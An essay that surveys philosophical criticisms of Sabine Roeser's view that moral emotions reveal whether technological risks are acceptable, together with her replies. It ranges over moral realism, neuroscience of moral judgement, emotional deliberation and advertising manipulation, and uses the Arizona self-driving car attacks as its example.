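# Criticisms of Sabine Roeser's emotion-based ethics of risk, and her replies

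## What Roeser claims about emotions and risk

Sabine Roeser is a professor of ethics at TU Delft in the Netherlands, where she has worked since 2001. She specializes in the ethics of risk, the study of when it is acceptable to expose people to possible harm. Her central claim is that emotions such as compassion, indignation and fear can reveal whether a technological risk is morally acceptable, and that people who decide about such risks should therefore consider these emotions.

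Roeser first set out the view in two 2006 papers. *A Particularist Epistemology* dealt with moral knowledge in general, and *The Role of Emotions in Judging the Moral Acceptability of Risks* applied the idea to technology. Her book *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011) contains the general theory, and a second book, *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), extends it to decisions about nuclear energy, climate change and public health. Most recently, she applied the approach to nuclear arsenals in *The Existential Risks of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

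The philosopher Sven Nyholm opens his commentary *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (2020) with a good test case for the idea. In December 2018 the *New York Times* reported that people in Arizona were attacking the self-driving cars that companies were testing on public streets. They threw rocks, slashed tyres and waved guns. In March of that year an experimental Uber car had hit and killed a pedestrian in the state. Nobody had asked the residents whether they agreed to the tests. One of them, a Mr O'Polka, told the newspaper, "I don't want to be their real-world mistake." Nyholm asks what, if anything, these people could learn about the ethics of their situation by consulting their own anger and fear.

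### Risk as a number, emotion as noise

On the conventional view of risk, regulators could learn very little from people's emotions. This view defines risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by the harm it would do, which experts usually measure in deaths per year. An analyst would estimate how often self-driving cars crash, compare that rate with human drivers' record, and approve tests of the cars if the expected benefit exceeded the expected harm.

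In the handbook chapter *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), Roeser argues that multiplying the probability of a harm by its size leaves out much of what matters. Suppose a nuclear plant has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, and one person dies every year on a stretch of road. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but Roeser holds that they can still differ morally. A town can make its road safer over time, whereas a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun and may harm future generations. The calculation also omits who runs the risk and who collects the benefit, whether the people exposed agreed to it, and whether the harm came from negligence. Moral philosophers raise similar complaints against utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise total benefit, which cost-benefit analysis closely resembles.

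In the conventional view, emotion is only a disturbance. This view draws on Dual Process Theory, popularized by Daniel Kahneman in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast, intuitive and emotional, and supplies rules of thumb that usually serve people well but sometimes mislead them. System 2 is slow, analytical and laborious, and is supposedly the source of reliable knowledge. If emotions belong to System 1, an angry resident is simply someone who has not yet thought analytically about the risk. Roeser was still arguing against this view of emotions as "gut reactions" in her 2024 talk *Emotions, Ethics, and Risky Technologies*.

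In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser describes a puzzle that arises from assuming that emotions are irrational. The psychologist Paul Slovic had found that laypeople judging a risk consider matters that experts' figures omit, such as fairness and whether the risk is voluntary. That seems a reason to listen to them. But research also showed that feelings drive much of lay judgement, which seems to count against listening if feelings are unreliable. Slovic's answer was that analysis should correct feeling. Roeser instead resolves the puzzle by rejecting the assumption that emotions are irrational. On her view, laypeople notice unfairness and lack of consent because they respond emotionally.

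The data are also consistent with other readings. A resident might first conclude, without emotion, that the tests are unfair and only then get angry. The anger would then result from a moral judgement and add nothing to it. To show that her reading is more than a possibility, Roeser needs a theory of what emotions are.

### From feeling to moral knowledge

She finds it in the cognitive theory of emotions, the view that emotions contain judgements or perceptions and are not mere feelings. Psychologists such as Nico Frijda and philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum have defended versions of it, and the handbook chapter *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* describes a consensus that emotions are valuable tools for gaining knowledge. Some theorists hold that the thought comes before the feeling and others that the feeling comes first, but Roeser thinks the two are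 inseparable. Her example is guilt, which involves the belief that one did something wrong but is not really guilt without the pangs. The anger in Arizona would likewise be both a surge of feeling and the judgement that the companies have no right to do this.

As evidence that such states matter, Roeser cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients who had lost the capacity to feel emotions after brain damage. Their IQ scores did not fall, and they still knew in the abstract that one should not lie, steal or kill. Yet they became rude and inconsiderate, could not make practical and moral judgements in concrete situations, and took risks in a gambling experiment that other people refuse. (Roeser places the damage in the amygdala, but the patients who made Damasio's argument famous had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain.) The cases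 support her claim that people need emotions to judge particular situations, but they do not show that all moral knowledge requires emotions, since the patients kept their general moral knowledge.

Even if emotions contain judgements, those judgements might be worthless. Roeser gives them some standing on the basis of ethical intuitionism, the view that people know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from other beliefs. On this view, moral arguments must eventually rest on beliefs that are not themselves argued for. Her example in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions: Reply to Critics* (2020) is the belief that all human beings have equal worth. A racist can deny it and reason coherently from the denial. His mistake is his starting point, and further argument may not change it, though an appeal to compassion might.

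Like most intuitionists, Roeser also denies that a single principle can give the right answer in every case. People have to look at how the features of each situation combine. An employee in a test car and a pedestrian crossing in front of it may face the same probability of injury, but it matters that the employee signed up for the job.

Intuitions can amount to knowledge only if there are moral truths to know, so Roeser also defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Without such truths, she writes in the 2018 book, we "might just as well throw dice or appoint a dictator". She holds that moral truths supervene on ordinary facts, which means that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ factually. Whether the tests wronged the residents depends on what the companies did, whom they asked and how the cars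 behave on the road. On her view, though, someone could know all of that and still fail to see that the tests were wrong. Moral realism is the most contested part of her theory, and she grants that a reader can accept her account of emotions without it.

Earlier intuitionists were also realists, but they thought that people grasp moral truths through reason, and they compared intuitions to mathematical axioms. Sentimentalists based morality on emotion and took both to be subjective. Roeser's view, which she calls affectual intuitionism, keeps the realism of the intuitionists but gives emotions the role that intuitionists gave to reason.

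In her 2018 book, Roeser divides her position into three claims: moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge, they contain moral judgements, and moral intuitions are "paradigmatically", or typically, moral emotions. She presents each claim as stronger than the last, though the first seems the most demanding because it says emotions are necessary. "Paradigmatically" allows exceptions, and in her 2020 reply she accepts that some intuitions may be purely rational. She also says there that she argues for the importance of emotions "rather than necessity", which is hard to reconcile with the book's wording. A middle reading best fits Damasio's patients, on which a person can reason about ethics in general without feeling much but needs emotions to understand what is at stake in a particular case.

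Roeser compares moral emotions with colour vision to explain how a feeling could become knowledge. The comparison has parallel steps, and the example here is a resident of Arizona who both sees and feels.

| Step | Colour vision | Moral emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | She can see colours | She can feel moral emotions |
| Experience | She sees a white car | She feels indignation at the test |
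| Belief, unless something refutes it | The car is white | The test wrongs her |
| Condition | The belief is true and she has good grounds for it | The belief is true and she has good grounds for it |
| Result | She knows the colour of the car | She knows that the test wrongs her |

In her reply, Roeser stresses that comparing moral perception to seeing colour is an analogy, and that the two also differ. She says people need their senses, and often science, to establish the facts, and emotions to be sensitive to the moral side of those facts. Benjamin De Mesel, in *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* (2016), agrees with critics that the comparison with colour fails in several crucial respects. He proposes seeing someone's emotion, such as a friend's sadness, as a better comparison. This would suit Roeser at least as well, because people often recognise sadness directly, sometimes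 get it wrong, and get better at it as they come to know someone.

### What the anger could reveal

Roeser holds that different emotions draw attention to different values. In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk* (2016), she and Udo Pesch connect indignation with violations of autonomy, when someone imposes a risk on people against their will. They connect sympathy and empathy with the fair distribution of risks and benefits, and fear with threats to well-being. They also connect enthusiasm with the good a technology could do, so the theory is not inherently opposed to technology.

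O'Polka's remark closely fits the first of these pairings. He objects to being used in someone else's experiment, and the value at stake is consent. Fairness is also at stake, because people on the street bear a risk from which a company hopes to profit. In her essay *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, Roeser adds the right to be listened to, which may explain why even a safe test could make people angry if nobody had consulted them.

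In *Ethical Intuitions about Risks* (2007), Roeser conceded that intuitions are a bad guide to how large a risk is and defended them only as judgements of whether it is morally acceptable. A resident angry about self-driving cars, for example, could be entirely wrong about how often they hit people and still be right that the companies should have asked for residents' consent. Being right about consent would not excuse slashing the cars' tyres.

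### Correcting a mistaken emotion

Roeser describes emotions as fallible from the start, and she disputes that this weakens her theory. She points out that empirical knowledge and logical reasoning are fallible too, and that moral knowledge needs all three. Each also needs its own kind of check, because nobody can test an argument by observation alone or establish a fact by logic alone. She does not discuss the Arizona case in her reply, but the same checks would apply to it.

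Crash data are the first facts to consider, and they might calm the residents or alarm them further. Other facts help show whether the anger is aimed at the right target. The cars attacked in the *Times* story belonged to Waymo, but the car that had killed someone was Uber's, so a resident who threw a rock because "these cars kill people" was generalising from another company's car.

The resident can use logic to test whether his complaint is consistent. Residents also share the road with learner drivers, and nobody asked for their consent to that. Someone might reply that nearly every driver was once a learner and that the whole town benefits from having new drivers, whereas a company gets most of the benefit from its tests. That seems a reasonable answer, but it shifts the complaint from consent towards fairness, which gives the resident a clearer idea of what he is angry about.

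The remaining check is distinctive because it uses emotions to correct emotions. Roeser argues that sympathy, empathy and compassion allow people to take up another point of view and reconsider their first reaction, and that works of fiction can train this capacity. An angry resident might think of the test-car employee confronted with a gun, or of a blind neighbour who could get about alone in a driverless car. Roeser also wants experts such as engineers, whose enthusiasm or need for funding can bias them, to imagine themselves as potential victims of what they build.

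Fear of flying often survives good statistics about air safety, and Roeser advises presenting facts in an emotionally accessible way, for example by pointing out benefits to people who dwell on a small risk. She treats fear and disgust as especially ambiguous, since either can reflect a phobia or prejudice as easily as a real moral concern. But she does not dismiss them. Scientists turned out to be more worried about nanotechnology than the public was, and she infers that their fear came from knowing more about it. James Hutton, a philosopher at TU Delft, also defends the idea that emotions can yield ethical knowledge. He thinks that even people with unreliable emotions can gain such knowledge, but only if they learn to notice when an emotion does not fit its object. Much then depends on whether people can do this while they are angry or frightened.

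Some critics of Roeser's theory, including Nyholm, doubt that emotions reveal moral truths rather than what people already value. Others worry about public discussion that starts from feelings. Steffen Steinert notes in *Unleashing the Constructive Potential of Emotions* (2020) that collective anger has often fuelled hatred and violence. Ross Buck and Whitney Davis warned of emotional marketing that leads people to accept risks mindlessly, in a chapter of *Emotions and Risky Technologies* (2010), which Roeser edited.

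## Whether emotions give knowledge of moral truths

Dylan Evans, a behavioural scientist then at University College Cork, wrote the harshest criticism of Roeser's theory. It appeared in her 2010 collection *Emotions and Risky Technologies*, after she had commented on several drafts. Evans thinks all her claims about emotions as a guide to acceptable risk depend on moral realism, because emotions cannot perceive moral truths if there are none. He says he has no space to refute moral realism in general, so he attacks the argument that Roeser, in her 2006 paper on the acceptability of risks, called the main one for it.

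### Evans on circular reasoning

In Evans's reconstruction, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If there were no moral truths, there would be no objective standard for evaluating a situation.
2. Our moral intuitions tell us clearly that certain practices are wrong.
3. So there are moral truths.

Evans grants that the argument is valid but objects that it is circular. Intuitions can establish that a practice really is wrong only if they are good guides to the truth, which is what Roeser set out to prove. Roeser anticipates the objection in the 2006 paper, where she admits that the argument may sound like "wishful thinking or circular reasoning". She answers that it is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Evans calls this answer disingenuous and says that denying the circularity cannot hide it.

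He dismisses it too quickly. An inference to the best explanation can start from the bare fact that people have certain intuitions, which even opponents of moral realism accept. Nearly everyone feels that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. If moral truths best explained this feeling, it would be evidence for them, and the reasoning would not be circular. But upbringing could also explain the feeling, and so could the advantage our ancestors gained from protecting children. Roeser needs to find something that moral truths explain and that upbringing and evolution do not.

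Roeser's 2020 reply to critics makes it harder to show that emotions give knowledge of moral truths. She takes Derek Parfit to mean that moral truths do not causally interact with empirical ones, and she agrees. The wrongness of an action changes nothing in the world until somebody understands it and acts. But a person's indignation is an empirical fact. If the wrongness of the Arizona tests did not cause the residents' indignation, something else did, presumably the companies' failure to ask them. Someone who denies that there are moral truths could fully accept that explanation. A realist might answer that not every explanation must be causal, but Roeser does not develop this answer in the reply and leaves the longer defence of realism to her 2011 book.

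Roeser does not seem to have answered the charge of circularity directly. Her introduction to the 2010 collection summarises Evans's chapter without mentioning the charge, and her 2020 reply does not discuss him. The following answer is reconstructed from her claim in that reply that moral arguments eventually rest on beliefs nobody can argue for further. Nobody can prove that eyesight is reliable without relying on eyesight or another sense, yet few people conclude that they learn nothing by looking. If every basic source of knowledge has this problem, it is no special objection to moral emotions.

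That is a decent defence against the charge of circularity, but an astrologer could defend astrology in the same way. We trust eyesight partly because what we see usually agrees with what we touch, what instruments measure and what other people see. Roeser would have to show that moral emotions have a similar record of agreement with other evidence.

### What a person's anger is evidence of

Evans also denies that the cognitive theory of emotions helps Roeser. He agrees that emotions could contain judgements and also be perceptions of moral reality, but argues that this possibility is no evidence for moral realism. He adds that when Martha Nussbaum calls emotions judgements of value, "value" means whatever helps or hinders a person's own aims, which need not be moral. The first point is right, since judgements can be false. The second is less convincing for guilt, since people can feel guilty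 about the very thing they wanted.

Evans thinks emotions are evidence about the people who have them. Suppose a woman gets angry when she reads that a businessman nearly bankrupted his company and then retired with a fat pension. We can infer from her anger that she values accountability and fairness, but not that the pension was unfair.

Evans uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory, which links particular emotions to particular moral concerns, to show how such inferences could help in a dispute about genetically modified crops. An opponent who mostly expresses fear is probably worried about harm to people who eat the crops. An angry opponent may be thinking of corporations that profit at the expense of small farmers, and a disgusted opponent may be thinking of tampering with God's creation. Evans thinks that once the concern is clear, emotions have no further role, and the remaining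 question is the statistical one of how likely the bad outcome is.

In her introduction to the collection, Roeser describes this as a disagreement between a descriptive claim and a normative one. Evans thinks emotions show which values people have, while Roeser thinks they give access to what actually matters morally. The descriptive claim is easier to defend, and it is enough reason to listen to Mr O'Polka, because if it is true, his anger gives information about what he objects to.

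But Evans is wrong that only statistics remain. Suppose a town learns that its residents are angry about self-driving cars being tested without their consent, and that the cars would prevent two deaths a year. More statistics could not settle whether preventing two deaths justifies testing without consent. Somebody has to weigh the deaths prevented against the lack of consent, and Evans does not explain how.

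Evans also leaves out a possible position. Roeser had described her theory to him as a "third way" between Kant, who excluded emotion from moral judgement, and Hume, who based morality on it. Evans calls this incoherent and says that some dichotomies leave no room for a middle. But Felicitas Kraemer defends a middle position in the same collection. As Roeser summarises it, Kraemer thinks that values are projections of our emotions but that we can still assess them by our culture's standards of rationality. On that view, a resident's anger could be unreasonable even if no moral truth exists apart from human responses. This would not support Roeser's moral realism, but it would give emotions some moral weight without it.

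### Nyholm's argument without moral perception

Sven Nyholm is much friendlier to Roeser. He agrees that people should consult their emotions about risky technologies, but thinks she defends this with more philosophy than she needs. Nyholm finds two separate ideas in her 2018 book. One is that emotions "point" us towards our values, and the other is that they are perceptions of moral aspects of the world. He builds an argument from the pointing alone:

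1. Our emotions make clear to us what our values are.
2. Ethical reasoning should make use of the full range of our values.
3. So ethical reasoning, including reasoning about technological risks, should consult our emotions.

Nyholm supports the first premise by saying that to value something is partly to care about it emotionally. He grants that a furious person may forget the importance of tolerance or honesty, so he relies on people's emotions over time rather than single outbursts. Someone who rejected the second premise might count only efficiency and profit, or leave the choice of values to technical experts. Nyholm regards leaving the choice to experts as a refusal to take part responsibly in ethical argument. He allows some values to count for more than others in some situations. After a natural disaster, for example, people can sensibly put saving lives ahead of sustainability for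 a while.

Nyholm counts it as an advantage that the argument makes no reference to moral facts, because the idea that moral facts can be perceived is unpopular even among moral realists. In a survey of mostly academic philosophers about ten years earlier, 56.4 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But prominent realists such as Parfit and Thomas Scanlon hold that moral truths do not exist anywhere in space or time and that nobody perceives them. Ronald Dworkin joked that if we could causally interact with moral properties, there would have to be moral particles, perhaps called "morons". According to Parfit and Scanlon, people come to know moral truths by thinking through arguments, and accept some claims, such as that agony is bad, because they are plausible in themselves.

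Roeser accepts that the rest of her view does not require realism, but thinks realism makes it stronger. She also objects that the remarks Nyholm quotes ridicule her position without arguing against it. In a footnote, she names Jonathan Dancy, Terence Cuneo, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch as realists whose views are close to hers. Her complaint about the quotations is fair, but naming philosophers with similar views does little to show that realism is true. Nyholm himself allows that she could be right and most philosophers wrong.

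Nyholm said that people settle moral disagreements by giving each other arguments. Roeser replies that coherent arguments are not enough. Her main argument is the example of a racist who reasons coherently from a false starting point. She compares this to a scientist who reasons well but from false data, and so cannot reliably reach true conclusions.

The example is a problem for Nyholm, because a racist's contempt reveals his values just as O'Polka's anger reveals his. If ethical reasoning should use the full range of our values, the racist seems entitled to use his contempt. Nyholm needs a way to rule it out, but emotions cannot provide one if they only reveal what a person already values.

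However, he can find one in Parfit's kind of realism. If all human beings have equal worth, the racist starts from a falsehood, whether or not anyone perceives that worth through an emotion. The example therefore supports the need for true premises, but not moral perception.

Compassion might still reach someone whom arguments fail to move, as Roeser suggests, but propaganda changes minds too, so Roeser would have to show that compassion puts him in a better position to judge. It might plausibly do so by drawing his attention to things he had ignored, such as another person's grief or her plans for her children. But these are ordinary facts about her rather than moral truths, and Nyholm could agree that compassion helps people notice them.

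Roeser's argument for moral perception is stronger for particular cases than for general claims. "Agony is bad" is a general claim, and Roeser accepts that people might know some general claims because they are plausible in themselves. But someone who knows that consent and safety matter still has to judge how the two combine on a particular street in Arizona. General principles do not settle this, and Roeser thinks emotions are especially good for making such judgements. A critic could reply that this takes good judgement rather than perception of a special kind of fact. Even so, the argument identifies a role for emotions that is largely missing from Nyholm's account of moral argument.

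### Hayenhjelm on distant risks and correct emotions

Madeleine Hayenhjelm, a philosopher at Umeå University, agrees that emotions work well in particular cases if those cases are also simple and immediate. Someone who sees a baby left outdoors in the baking sun, or a car speeding through a street full of children, can see nearly everything relevant. But decisions about risk are seldom like this. The harm has not happened yet, the victims may be anonymous or unborn, and the hazard may be invisible, as air pollution is. In such cases people respond to a description, and its writer has already chosen what to emphasize.

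Roeser answers that emotions also play a part in deliberation about complex and faraway situations, and that abstract thinking can overlook what an event means for people. She accepts the objection that moral emotions are more fallible in complex cases, as she had written herself, but replies that reasoning is too. That is true, but it does not remove the worry that emotions depend on how a case is described. A resident who reads "pilot programme" and one who reads "experiment on the public" may feel quite differently about the same tests. Roeser's best remedy is to have people compare several descriptions before they trust what they feel, which requires a good deal of unemotional checking.

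Hayenhjelm also asks how anyone could tell a correct moral emotion from one that merely reflects a person's upbringing. People who disagree about whether a snake is dangerous can find out whether it is poisonous, but no such observation will settle a disagreement about whether an act is cruel or just. Roeser would have people check their emotions with compassion, among other things, but Hayenhjelm asks how we know that compassion is the right tool.

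Roeser replies that the moral truths themselves are the standard. This explains what would make an emotion correct, but not how anyone could tell whether it is, because people can reach those truths only through the capacities in doubt. She also recommends deliberation with people who see things differently, and warns that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement because it hides shared errors. This is sensible advice and a partial answer. If an emotion survives new facts, a test for consistency and a serious attempt to take the other side's point of view, we have some reason to trust it. That reason is weaker than the one we have for trusting our eyes, since two thoughtful people can go through the same steps and still disagree.

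Hayenhjelm's remaining concern is whether moral emotions are correct by default, as Roeser's comparison with colour vision suggests. When someone gets a colour wrong, the cause is usually outside her eyesight, such as poor lighting or a strange angle, and she can see the colour correctly in better conditions. A mistaken moral emotion often comes from a mistaken belief that is part of the emotion itself. To correct it, the person has to replace that belief, and must already know which belief is better.

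I think this is the most damaging of Hayenhjelm's points.

Roeser replies that emotions are not by definition more fallible than other sources of knowledge. But even if people are fallible in every domain, they could still be right far more often about colours than about morals.

### Importance or necessity

The 2018 book's first claim is that moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge. Hayenhjelm thinks the plausibility of this claim depends on what moral knowledge is. Emotions may well be necessary for knowing how to treat people in a concrete situation. They seem less necessary for analysing a complicated case, and even less necessary for knowing moral truths that someone could write down and teach.

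Roeser replies that she argues for the importance of emotions "rather than necessity", which would meet the objection if she kept to it. But in the same reply she says that moral understanding requires an emotional sensitivity that observation and logic cannot replace. In her chapter in the 2010 collection she wrote more bluntly, "Emotions are necessary for moral knowledge, but they are no guarantee for success." If she gives up the claim that emotions are necessary, she comes close to Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues against her in that collection that a judgement about risk can be right without emotion, though emotions improve its quality.

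Steffen Steinert asks why emotional intuitions should be privileged if some moral intuitions are unemotional. Intuitionists usually compare moral intuitions to the grasp of mathematical axioms, which involves no emotion. Roeser answers that her theory compares intuitions to perception, not to axioms. She sees no need for all intuitions to be of one kind, and remarks that "parsimony is overrated". This leaves Steinert's question mostly open, although she suggests that general moral beliefs grow out of concrete experiences, which tend to be more emotional.

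### Brain damage and psychopathy

Roeser's evidence that emotions are necessary for moral knowledge comes from people who lack normal emotions, mainly Damasio's patients, who struggled with concrete moral judgements. Since the best-known of them had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, later studies of other patients with the same damage are the most relevant test of her claim.

These patients do make moral judgements about particular cases, at least on paper. *How does morality work in the brain?*, a research review, reports that Koenigs and colleagues found such patients significantly more likely to give utilitarian answers to hard personal dilemmas.

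A typical dilemma of this kind is whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. The utilitarian answer is yes, because more people survive. *How does morality work in the brain?* also notes that the patients have trouble representing the abstract consequences of their decisions, so a lack of emotion may not be their only problem.

Other groups with blunted emotions answer similarly. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a paper about people who have difficulty identifying their own feelings, notes that patients with frontal brain injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes chose the utilitarian option more often than healthy people and people with other brain damage did. In one study it cites, patients with ventromedial damage also showed less arousal, measured by skin conductance, when they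 faced personal dilemmas.

The results support Roeser's view that emotions affect moral judgement, but they do not establish that the patients lack moral knowledge, which depends on whether their utilitarian answers are wrong. In her 2012 handbook chapter, Roeser reports that Joshua Greene and Peter Singer conclude the opposite from brain research, that utilitarian judgements are better because they come from reason. She replies that the role of emotion in respect for persons shows the limits of utilitarianism. Each side needs a moral theory to decide which group of people is judging badly, and brain data cannot provide one.

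In a further experiment, reported in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave a standard set of dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. These patients approved of the utilitarian options significantly less often than the comparison group, and rejected actions that would harm even one person. Their skin conductance showed more emotional arousal. It would be odd to conclude that hippocampal damage gives people more moral knowledge, but one might expect their greater emotion to do so if less emotion meant less moral knowledge.

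Roeser's 2018 book also uses the example of sociopaths, who can reason well but lack emotions such as compassion and guilt. The research on psychopathy is divided. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* cites four studies, including one by Cima and colleagues, in which psychopathy did not affect people's decisions about moral dilemmas, and three in which it made them more willing to sacrifice one person for many. The studies may conflict partly because they asked different questions. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), researchers have linked psychopathy to utilitarian choices about what to do, but not to utilitarian judgements about what is right. Psychopathic people may be able to tell right from wrong but not be motivated to act on it.

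Another test asks people to separate moral violations, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a version by Aharoni and colleagues, who told participants that exactly half the items belonged in each category. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict worse performance, and intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in the answers. But people who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. This is some evidence for Roeser, since it links an emotional deficit to poorer moral classification, though intelligence evidently helped a great deal.

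Knowing what other people consider wrong may also differ from judging it wrong oneself. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy involves differences in both kinds of judgment. The participants were ordinary workers with varying levels of psychopathic traits, so the finding may not apply to psychopaths in prison.

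Roeser could use this distinction to defend a version of the claim that moral knowledge requires emotion. She could hold that such knowledge had to begin with people who felt something, even if others can now learn it from them. A colour-blind driver can know that the top traffic light is red because other people have told him, but somebody had to see colours first. A psychopath might know in the same way that cruelty is wrong, so not everyone would need moral emotions to have moral knowledge. Studies of patients and psychopaths cannot test whether moral knowledge had to begin with emotion, because the people in them grew up among others whose emotions were intact.

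## Manipulation, panic and emotion in public debate

Roeser intends her theory for public decisions, where companies, campaigners and governments all try to influence what people feel. A critic could agree that Mr O'Polka's anger revealed a real wrong and still think it reckless to start a town's debate from anger.

### The technocratic and populist pitfalls

Roeser writes in The Philosophers' Magazine that governments already handle public emotion badly in two ways. In the technocratic pitfall, officials follow the experts' calculations and ignore public alarm. In the populist pitfall, they treat the alarm as decisive and ban or restrict the technology. Either way, nobody discusses the values behind the emotions.

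Roeser and Pesch describe an extreme case of the technocratic pitfall. The Dutch government wanted to store captured carbon dioxide at Barendrecht. At the start of a local debate about the plan, two ministers told the audience that its views did not really matter, because they had already decided. The audience was furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan. Groningen, another region intended for storage, then refused to become the "drain of the Netherlands".

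Roeser's example of the populist pitfall is Germany's exit from nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. She says the government decided on it immediately and "without any public debate", which is an overstatement. Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, a 2002 law had already provided for a phase-out, and the government consulted an ethics commission before parliament voted in June 2011. Her description better fits the government's first step, ordering the oldest reactors to shut down within days of the accident.

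In her 2024 talk, Roeser defined the populist pitfall differently, as using "irrational emotions" to create support for risky technologies. Governments that give in to fear and companies that stir up enthusiasm have opposite aims, but neither ask whether the emotion is appropriate. The newer definition also covers advertising, where the worry about manipulation is most serious.

### How emotional deliberation works

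Roeser's alternative to both pitfalls is emotional deliberation, in which a public discussion begins with people's emotions and then examines the values behind them. Roeser and Pesch list eight considerations for organising such a discussion, and Roeser's 2018 book gives ten. Members of the public, politicians and experts take part as equals, at a round table if the group is small. With a larger group, the moderator asks the audience questions and displays people's ideas on a screen. Experts supply scientific information when it helps but try not to dominate. The organisers explain in advance what will happen to people's contributions, and the outcome cannot already be decided.

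Moderators often tell emotional speakers to be rational. Roeser and Pesch propose that they instead ask questions such as "What are you afraid of?" and "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" Suppose a moderator asked these questions of an Arizona resident who is angry about self-driving car tests. He might say that he would worry less if every test car had a safety driver and kept to low speeds. The company's engineers could then address his concern about safety with crash data. But he might instead object that the company never asked for the town's consent, in which case neither crash data nor changes to the cars would satisfy him.

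He can examine the emotion further by asking whether he can understand the viewpoint of someone from the other group, perhaps a neighbour who can no longer drive. He can also ask how he would solve the problem if he were in charge, which forces him to consider what the town would lose by banning the tests.

Roeser and Pesch add that an emotion that persists despite scientific evidence is probably about something else, such as distrust of the authorities. Such persistence is a good reason to ask what the emotion is about, but phobias also persist despite evidence.

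Governments already use participatory methods such as citizens' juries and consensus conferences. Roeser and Pesch object that participants are expected to express their concerns in detached, analytical terms. They cite Paul Hoggett and Simon Thompson's argument that this excludes people without training in that style, for example in working-class communities. This argument for emotional deliberation does not depend on moral realism or on any theory of emotions.

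Roeser and Pesch expect emotional deliberation to be fairer, produce morally better decisions and make people more willing to accept the outcome, but they do not report a trial of it. The Barendrecht case shows how badly people can react to a sham consultation, but any method with an open outcome would have avoided that, including a conventional citizens' jury. To find out what talking about emotions adds, researchers would have to give similar groups the same information and influence over the decision, and have moderators ask about emotions in only half of the groups. In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, Roeser and Steinert (2023) still called for more work on how policy makers could best implement the approach, and suggested citizen panels as one place to study it.

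### What advertisers do with emotion

Buck and Davis, a communication scientist and a lawyer, argue in Roeser's 2010 collection that advertisers produce a "mindless acceptance of risk" by distracting people from a danger and creating memories and feelings that make it harder to recognise. Tobacco companies associated smoking with youth, health, sex and independence, and one used a cartoon camel that appealed to children. When governments restricted advertising, the industry turned to sponsoring motor racing and placing smoking scenes in films. Buck and Davis report that some anti-smoking advertisements, which tobacco companies made as part of legal settlements, increased smoking among young people. They suspect the unspoken message was that cool, independent kids smoke.

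Buck and Davis's example of swimming pools is more troubling for Roeser. From 1963 until about 1971, American manufacturers advertised above-ground pools with pictures of people diving into them. The pools were only 48 inches deep, so diving into them could break a person's neck. Buck and Davis think the pictures created a shared expectation that diving was normal, which parents and children passed on long after the advertisements stopped. If they are right, someone's enthusiasm can come from a campaign he has never seen. If a moderator asked him why he felt that way, he could answer honestly without mentioning the campaign.

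Tracing an emotion to a value would not necessarily expose manipulation. A young smoker's enthusiasm may well stem from a desire for independence and friendship, which are worth valuing. The advertiser has distorted the connection between those values and cigarettes. Participants therefore also have to ask whether the product serves the value, which is largely a question of fact. Emotional deliberation can address that question, but only if a participant knows the answer and has no interest in hiding it.

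Buck and Davis think public warnings fail when they are unemotional, and they recommend ones that attract attention, stay in the memory and arouse emotion. Canada has put graphic pictures on cigarette packets since 2000. In surveys of 15,000 smokers in four countries, the more emotional labels produced greater awareness and smokers judged them more effective, though this does not establish that more smokers quit. Buck and Davis also suggest that campaigns exposing the tobacco industry's lies succeed by arousing resentment and indignation. If so, moral emotions can help people resist manipulation, as Roeser would hope.

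But a frightening label on a cigarette packet is also an attempt to change behaviour through feeling, and the smoker cannot argue back. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa, in the same collection, calls it "facile, if not fatuous" to conclude that we should manipulate emotions benevolently, and asks who "we" would be. He eventually allows some benevolent manipulation, provided it is as transparent as possible.

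There is a tension in Roeser's own position. In The Philosophers' Magazine she writes that risk communication should not be the marketing of a point of view, yet she also recommends emotional appeals in climate campaigns to create a "sense of urgency". The people who design such a campaign have reached their conclusion before the audience says anything. She could reply that climate change really is urgent, so the appeal helps people appreciate a truth, whereas cigarette advertising hides one. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on evidence about climate and tobacco that the emotions aroused by the two campaigns cannot supply.

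### Empathy, anger and art

Steffen Steinert's objection applies even when nobody is manipulating the public's emotions. He cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's argument that empathy can motivate cruelty, and notes that fear is usually a large factor when people reject outsiders. He accepts that even collective anger can do good if people channel it well, so he concludes that emotions are constructive only within suitable institutions and procedures. He finds Roeser's ten recommendations helpful for a single meeting but doubts they would easily work on a broader scale.

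Steinert also doubts that art makes people more compassionate, and says he could find no empirical study showing that it does. He had been more hopeful a year earlier in *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development* (Roeser and Steinert 2019), where he and Roeser argued that art about technology can make ethical questions concrete and broaden people's viewpoints. The two positions are compatible, because a film can make someone think about a risk without making her more compassionate.

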